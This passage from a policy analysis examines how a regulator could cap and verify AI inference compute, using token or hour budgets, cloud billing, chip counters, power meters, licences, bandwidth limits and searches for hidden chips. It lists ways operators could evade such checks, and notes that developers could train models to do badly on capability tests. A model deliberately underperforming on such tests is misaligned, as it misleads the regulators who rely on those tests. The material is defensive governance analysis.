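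Developers would want to look inefficient in the agency's tests. A developer could submit an older model, or hold back a faster method until after the review. The agency could compare the test results with the token output of the developer's own data centres, and use the efficiency of open-weight models as a minimum standard, because it is public. It would still miss secret methods that nobody used during the review. The agency would also face steady pressure from customers and companies to postpone each cut, and it might give in.

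### Tokens weighted by capability

A regulator could instead set the budget in tokens. A developer that halved the compute per token would then get no extra tokens. Tokens from more capable models could count for more, so switching to a better model would use up the budget faster. The 240,000 copies in the example, each writing 50 tokens a second, produce about 1 trillion tokens a day.

However, agents read many more tokens than they write. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested coding agents using Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. About 90% of the tokens were text that the system had already processed and stored, and only about 3% were output, but output made up half of the cost at list prices. If the regulator counted every token equally, a fleet of coding agents that wrote 1 trillion tokens a day would use 28 to 40 trillion tokens of its allowance. If the regulator counted only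 output, developers could make their agents read far more and write less.

Any choice of weights would favour some tasks over others. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that, for some pairs of tasks, the cheaper one becomes the more expensive when the relative price of input and output tokens crosses a threshold. Depending on the weights, a task that reads a long archive and writes a page could use more or less of the budget than one that writes a long program.

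The capability weights would be even harder to set. Ranking the models isn't enough, because the regulator must also decide whether a token from the better model counts twice as much or ten times as much. Zhu's results show how uncertain the gaps between models are. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed. But under two of the three statistical methods, the estimated yearly fall in prices shrank by 0.40 to 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, which is similar to Zhu's main estimate of 0.51.

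Developers could exploit a token budget by training models to do badly on the tests that set how much their tokens count, making each token hold more text, or teaching models to reason internally without writing out their thoughts. A model trained to be brief would also do more work per token, so the budget would still become less restrictive, though probably more slowly.

### Human-equivalent hours

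Under a budget in human-equivalent hours, a regulator would count each completed task as the time a competent person would need to do it, and cap the total. A limit equivalent to a million full-time workers would allow about 2 billion hours a year. Better chips, smaller models and shorter answers would not change how much work the limit allows, because none of them changes how long a person would take.

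The regulator would need a standard time for every kind of work, a way to tell whether the AI had succeeded, and records of what customers asked it to do. Researchers already do some of this for software. METR rates tasks by how long they take skilled people, and Redwood Research has measured the longest tasks that models can usually complete at various fractions of the human cost, from a quarter to a thirty-second. But these tests use tasks that researchers chose and timed in advance. Estimates for a whole company's work are much less certain. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce spans a 750-fold range.

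A developer could break a week's project into many small requests that each looked trivial, or record useful drafts as failures. Some work has no sensible equivalent in human time, such as spending one morning reading every document a government has ever published. The measure would also ignore quality and speed, so a plan far better than any person's would count the same as an ordinary one. And the developer would have to inspect its customers' work in detail, which many would refuse.

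Neither unit looks reliable enough to be the legal limit, but both could help an agency decide when to lower a limit set in FLOP. A reasonable design would schedule a roughly threefold cut each year and let the agency correct the schedule when tests showed that it was too fast or too slow. If the agency failed to act, the limit would keep falling, so delay would no longer help those who want a looser cap.

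### Small models on home computers

Distillation, or training a small model to imitate a large one, can undo a cap all at once. If the small model needs a tenth as much compute per token, the capped developer can again run 2.4 million copies as soon as that model is ready. The small model will usually be worse at difficult tasks, but may be good enough for most of what customers want.

Small models can also run outside the budget, on consumer graphics cards that people already own. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models that fit on such a card were a year or less behind the frontier. If a card has a tenth of an H100's speed and reaches 20% utilisation, and a distilled model needs 10^11 FLOP per token, the card could run four copies at 50 tokens a second each. A million cards could then run 4 million copies, more than the example's developer ran before the cap. Slow memory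 would reduce that number in practice, and most people don't need four agents working around the clock.

A cap on developers would miss this work, as it would miss any use of open-weight models that other people run. A cap on states would include it in principle, but officials would have to count millions of graphics cards that people bought to play games. Aguirre expects the problem to grow as chips get cheaper, because powerful AI and ordinary computers may increasingly use the same hardware.

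The small models still depend on large ones. A commenter on MIRI's post argued that if distillation explains much of the fast catch-up, the result is less alarming for governance, since someone must first use the compute to build the large model. A limit on training would then also slow the arrival of more capable small models. A cap on inference alone would let developers keep training large models, and anyone with a good graphics card could run small versions of them about a year later.

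## Whether total inference can be measured and verified

A limit on total inference compute can be enforced only if someone can check how much inference an operator has run. A regulator would have to count the compute that operators declare, separate inference from training, and find undeclared chips. Cloud companies and chips already record most of the data needed for the count. Separating inference from training is harder, and undeclared chips are harder to find at smaller sites.

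### What cloud providers already record

AI developers often rent chips from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments have these companies keep records of their customers, much as banks must. A cloud provider knows who each customer is, which chips it rents and for how many hours, because it needs this information for billing. The customer can hardly falsify the hours, since the provider measures them.

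The provider can use the bill to calculate the most computing a customer could have done, just as a country's chip stock sets a ceiling on its use. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider doesn't have to look at the customer's code or data, because this maximum is the same whatever the customer ran.

Billing records can prove that an operator kept to its inference budget only if it has few spare chips. The capped developer in the earlier examples, with 240,000 copies, is allowed about 3.8 × 10^26 useful FLOP of inference a year. If it still has a million H100-equivalents, the maximum inference calculated from its bill is more than 80 times that allowance, so the bill cannot show that it complied. With 75,000 chips, the maximum is about six times the allowance, and most of the remaining gap comes from utilisation.

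Some developers own their data centres, so no bills record how much computing they use there. Heim and colleagues would put the same duties on a company that supplies its own computing, so that it couldn't escape them by calling the use internal. But the company would then keep its own records and have a reason to understate its use, so an outside auditor would have to check them.

AI companies also meter use in tokens. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service all report how many tokens each request uses, with separate counts for the model's internal reasoning and for text it has already processed. All four also limit how fast each customer can use a model. A regulator could easily ask for the monthly totals. To convert them into FLOP, it would need to know how much compute each model uses per token, which developers seldom publish. A developer would also have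 to meter its internal agents with the same system it uses for customers.

### Chip counters, power readings and metered licences

A budget that counts operations performed needs measurements from the hardware. AI chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, and a provider can measure how much data moves through a chip's memory and between machines. Heim and colleagues consider these measurements far more precise than billing records. The measurements still give only an upper limit, because some operations may contribute nothing to the customer's work.

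Power readings are cruder, but they come from outside the chip. A chip draws much more power when working than when idle, so a meter can show whether supposedly idle chips in a capped data centre really are idle. But power use doesn't rise in proportion to computation, and an inspector would have to calibrate the readings for each type of chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, suggests fitting existing hardware with power meters that detect tampering and report their readings remotely. These meters could show how much energy each chip used over time, but not what it was computing.

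Ansari rates energy metering for individual requests as speculative because no AI company offers it. A regulator doesn't need it for a total budget, since it can use the energy consumption of the whole site.

Metered licences would both measure and limit compute. Under offline licensing, a chip would need a digitally signed licence to run. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include offline licensing. In the metered version that Aguirre suggests, each licence would cover a set amount of compute. The operator could load the next licence by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

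A regulator would hold the capped developer to its budget by issuing licences for about 10^24 FLOP of inference a day. The developer could assign them to any of its chips, and chips without a licence would not run. This would largely answer the earlier objection that a use budget leaves idle chips which a state could switch to training within hours. But the developer would also need licences for its permitted training, and counting a chip's operations doesn't show whether they are for training or inference. The owner must also be unable to alter the chip, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives reasons to expect that attackers could hack the security features now on the market.

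The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things that parties could verify now or soon, but considers current methods inadequate for verifying the inner workings of a model. A total is also easier to check than the purpose of each workload because it can be estimated from several independent records. Bills, chip counters, power readings and chip sales should give roughly consistent figures, and a large gap would be a reason to investigate.

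Total inference compute doesn't show what the AI copies did with it. An operator could use its whole allowance for hacking or AI research, and the regulator would see the same total as if the operator had used it to answer customers' questions.

### Telling inference from training

Because a deployment budget exempts training, the regulator must also know which operations were inference. Cloud providers could classify workloads by their patterns of chip use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little contact with the internet. Serving customers tends to look different, because demand rises and falls and text constantly flows in and out.

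In their scheme, a provider would first collect examples of known workloads on each type of cluster it rents out. It would then ask each large customer what it was running, compare the answer with the measurements, and investigate unclear cases. Researchers have trained software on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs at MIT, and it identified which of ten kinds of AI model a job involved with 95% accuracy. Telling inference from training is a different task, and the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves under tidier conditions than a commercial data centre would have. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could bring in a regulator.

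A small error in classifying chips as training or inference could matter a great deal under a strict budget. Suppose the capped developer keeps 400,000 chips for training and research, and 5% of them run inference undetected. Those 20,000 chips could run 80,000 copies, a third of its allowance. The larger the training fleet is compared with the budget, the more accurate the classification has to be.

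Heim and colleagues also expect that a customer could cause errors deliberately by disguising its work, probably with some loss of performance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China might check on each other. They think power readings and similar measurements would probably not be enough to classify a well-resourced state's work. Temporary access to the state's code might make the method feasible, because inspectors would then have correctly labelled examples from the same data centres.

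The agreement would also have to specify how to count inference used in training, such as a model's attempts at practice problems, because a sensor can't distinguish it from ordinary use.

A regulator could reduce its dependence on classification by treating all compute as inference unless the operator proved otherwise:

inference counted = total compute − training that inspectors have confirmed

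Training mistaken for inference would then use up the operator's allowance, giving the operator a reason to keep good evidence. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method for ruling out secret training. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would repeat parts of the declared work to see whether they got the same results. If the register accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would remain for a violation. Inspectors would have to repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

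### Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips

Training and inference differ most in how much data the chips exchange. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly combine their corrections to its weights, known as gradients. Chips that run a finished model need fast connections within a small group, but the group only has to exchange text with the outside world.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to restrict what chips can do. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else, which can carry the tokens used in inference but not the gradients used in training. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing the operator's code, although inspectors would need physical access to the chips.

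By a rough calculation, a group of chips needs far less bandwidth for inference than for training. Under the assumptions in the first section, 128 H100s run about 500 copies, which together write about 25,000 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is about 100 kilobytes a second. If we allow 100 times as much for the text the copies read, the group needs about 10 megabytes a second. At two bytes per number, the gradient of a model with 10^12 weights is about 2 terabytes. Sending it once over a 10-megabyte-per-second connection would take more than two days, and a large training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

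The limit doesn't stop a group from training a model by itself. At 30% utilisation, 128 H100s would need about ten months to perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling on new training runs, and more than 800 years to perform 10^27. Researchers are also developing training methods that need much less communication, which might let groups train together over slow connections.

Limits on bandwidth could keep a country from switching its inference chips or idle chips to a large training run. But they aren't enough to enforce a deployment budget, because well-connected chips can also run inference. An operator could still run extra copies of a model on chips it has declared for training. To catch that, inspectors would have to confirm that those chips are being used for training.

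### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, divides verification into four checks. An inspector has to establish that declared work took place as described, that this work complied with the rules, that declared chips did no undeclared work, and that no large clusters are hidden. A violator would exploit the weakest check, so the system is only about as strong as that one.

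The paper describes six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four checks, so if one layer failed, the others might still catch a violation.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but serious security problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
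| Network taps | Separate devices read the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips after more research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Measurements of the hardware show whether declared work adds up to the expected total | Could be added to existing chips after more research; probably also needs trusted clusters for the analysis |
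| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to implement, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple and already used elsewhere, with uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence on their own | Already in use elsewhere and may need no cooperation, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

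The paper expects violators to be able to get around the layers that rely on chips and sensors until research has made substantial progress, but it gives no dates. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and monitor it, in less than two years. Among the experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board cites, the most optimistic estimated that hardware-based verification between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors with physical access to data centres can often substitute for the missing technology, so political willingness matters at least as much as engineering.

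The working paper covers only activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Among its verification layers, power sensors could miss a smaller deployment if its power use fell within their margin of error, and whistleblowers or interviews might miss it because few people would know about it. Chip features and network taps might still find it, since they record what each chip does.

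### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as an agreement's thresholds get lower. Inspectors can monitor each known chip however low the limit is, and can cut power to the whole site as a last resort. New chips come from a few factories that governments can watch. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find, because they leave fewer traces and could be mistaken for many more buildings.

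Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million were in China with no owner identified, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Many of that million may belong to ordinary companies that have never published their purchases, so it shouldn't be read as the number of chips in secret data centres. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the total, although it was looking just for large sites.

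Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with about 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and usually has cooling towers or chillers that look unusual for a building of its size. At 1 MW, the equipment looks much like that of hospitals and supermarkets. The 10 MW detection limit comes from a single open analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed the four below it. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

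It can also be hard to identify AI data centres from electricity records, because small sites are numerous and factories and cryptocurrency mines can draw steady power around the clock too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. They could not rule out a state hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

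Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. If inspectors can follow every new chip, they only need to find chips hidden before the agreement began. That hidden stock would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

### Small evasions under a national budget

A small hidden site would undermine a strict training cap much more than a national inference cap. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP of training in about four days at 30% utilisation. One successful run would break the MIRI draft's limit and produce a model that the state could copy freely. If the same cluster were used for inference at 20% utilisation, it could run about 40,000 copies, or 1% of the 4 million that a country with a million chips could run. The difference is smaller with a higher training limit, because the cluster would need more than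 ten years to reach Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP.

The effect of hidden chips also depends on the size of the budget. If an agreement held that country to 240,000 copies, the hidden 40,000 would exceed its allowance by 17%. To double its allowance, the country would need 60,000 undeclared chips. It could put them all in one large site, which satellites would be more likely to find, or spread them over 60 sites of 1,000 each. If each of the 60 had an independent 10% chance of discovery, inspectors would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. The real chances would not be fully independent, but a state would still need many hidden chips to exceed its total by a wide margin.

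Small evasions can add up, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an operator could combine a little undeclared use in known data centres with a few hidden chips, and suggests stricter thresholds for each check to allow for this. The million chips that may be unaccounted for worldwide could run about 4 million copies of an AI model if they all did inference. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards.

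The harm from a small evasion depends on what the copies do. An extra 40,000 customer-service agents would barely affect a country's labour market. But even 1,000 hidden chips could run about 4,000 copies, more than three times as many as in the group that formed in OpenAI's July test, and a state would probably use them for the work it least wanted inspectors to see. Small violations are therefore much less worrying if the budget is meant to limit the replacement of workers than if it is meant to prevent cyberattacks or secret AI research.

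### Commercial controls and capable states

Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they run. Fifteen build on products that major AI companies already offer, including token counts, customer identification, rate limits and account suspension. Two more might be ready in two or three years, two need longer research, and one, metering the power used by each request, is speculative. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed on five.

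A commercial product is only a starting point for regulation. The token counts come from the companies themselves, and Ansari rates whether the technology exists separately from whether it would work against someone determined to evade it. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a casual user, but none adequate and seventeen inadequate against a state that runs its own AI services. Such a state would run models in its own data centres, out of reach of the companies' meters and filters.

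Three mechanisms offer partial protection even then. Secure hardware can certify which model is running, and digital signatures can show whether anyone has altered a record of an agent's actions. Rate limits still matter when the state depends on a commercial platform to reach many customers.

These ratings matter less for a government that wants to cap its own companies' inference. It can require token records, audit the data centres and punish false reports, and most of the tools it would need already exist. An agreement between rival states can't rely on those tools, because each government could order its companies to falsify the records. Such an agreement would need inspectors, protected sensors or secure chips that neither side controlled alone.

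### Privacy

Measuring total inference reveals much less about individual users than monitoring their requests would. Cloud services are generally designed so that providers can't inspect customers' code and data, and the hours on a bill don't show what anyone asked a chatbot. Ansari compares checking individual requests to communications surveillance and says it is unclear how far privacy law would allow it. A regulator that wanted to exempt medicine or science from a budget would need some information about what requests were for, so each exemption would reduce privacy somewhat.

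Even total inference figures can be sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as the location and capacity of a country's chips could reveal strategic information. A national inference budget would presumably cover military and intelligence agencies, which may refuse to disclose how much AI they run.

Confidential computing could allow some checks without exposing the underlying records. Both sides would approve a program in advance and give it encrypted data on a secure chip. The program would release only its result, such as whether the total was under the limit. The board cautions that the technology probably isn't secure against every state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that the inspection system could leak secrets or concentrate power, and recommends limiting it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

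### Affiliates and several providers

An operator could also divide its use among subsidiaries, contractors or several cloud companies so that each account looked small. Heim and colleagues compare this to breaking up a large bank transaction to avoid an automatic report. They suggest that providers use the same reporting format and combine their records. Providers could also investigate who ultimately owns any customer that rents large amounts of computing, as banks do for high-risk clients.

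Adding up the records works well for measuring a total. If ten affiliates each rent 6,000 chips, the group is using 60,000 however it divides the work, and the regulator only needs to know that the affiliates belong to the same group. A rule about individual training runs or AI systems would also require evidence that the affiliates' chips had worked on the same task. If a cap applied to each developer, a friendly company with no formal connection to the operator could still escape notice.

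Companies in the same country could not get around a national budget by dividing use among themselves, but their use abroad could still go uncounted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent data centres in other jurisdictions to avoid checks based on chip location. Counting this use toward the budget of the renter's country would help only if the host country shared its records.

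### Cooperation by chipmakers

Most of these methods depend on the companies that make the chips. Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold, and may control the software for reading the counters. Only they can build metered licences or stronger security into new designs. Only a few companies would need persuading. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

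That concentration also creates a problem of trust. China would have reason to suspect that an American chip contained a hidden way to spy on it or switch it off, and the United States would have reason to suspect the same of a Chinese one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that several countries would have to audit the hardware and software together to build confidence that there were no such back doors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the most serious problems for verification inside the chip. For chips already in use, it favors devices that both sides have inspected.

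Chipmakers can't do much to secure the chips they have already sold. If existing chips prove too easy to alter, their owners would have to replace them or let inspectors watch them. A budget that began soon would then have to rely mainly on records and inspections.
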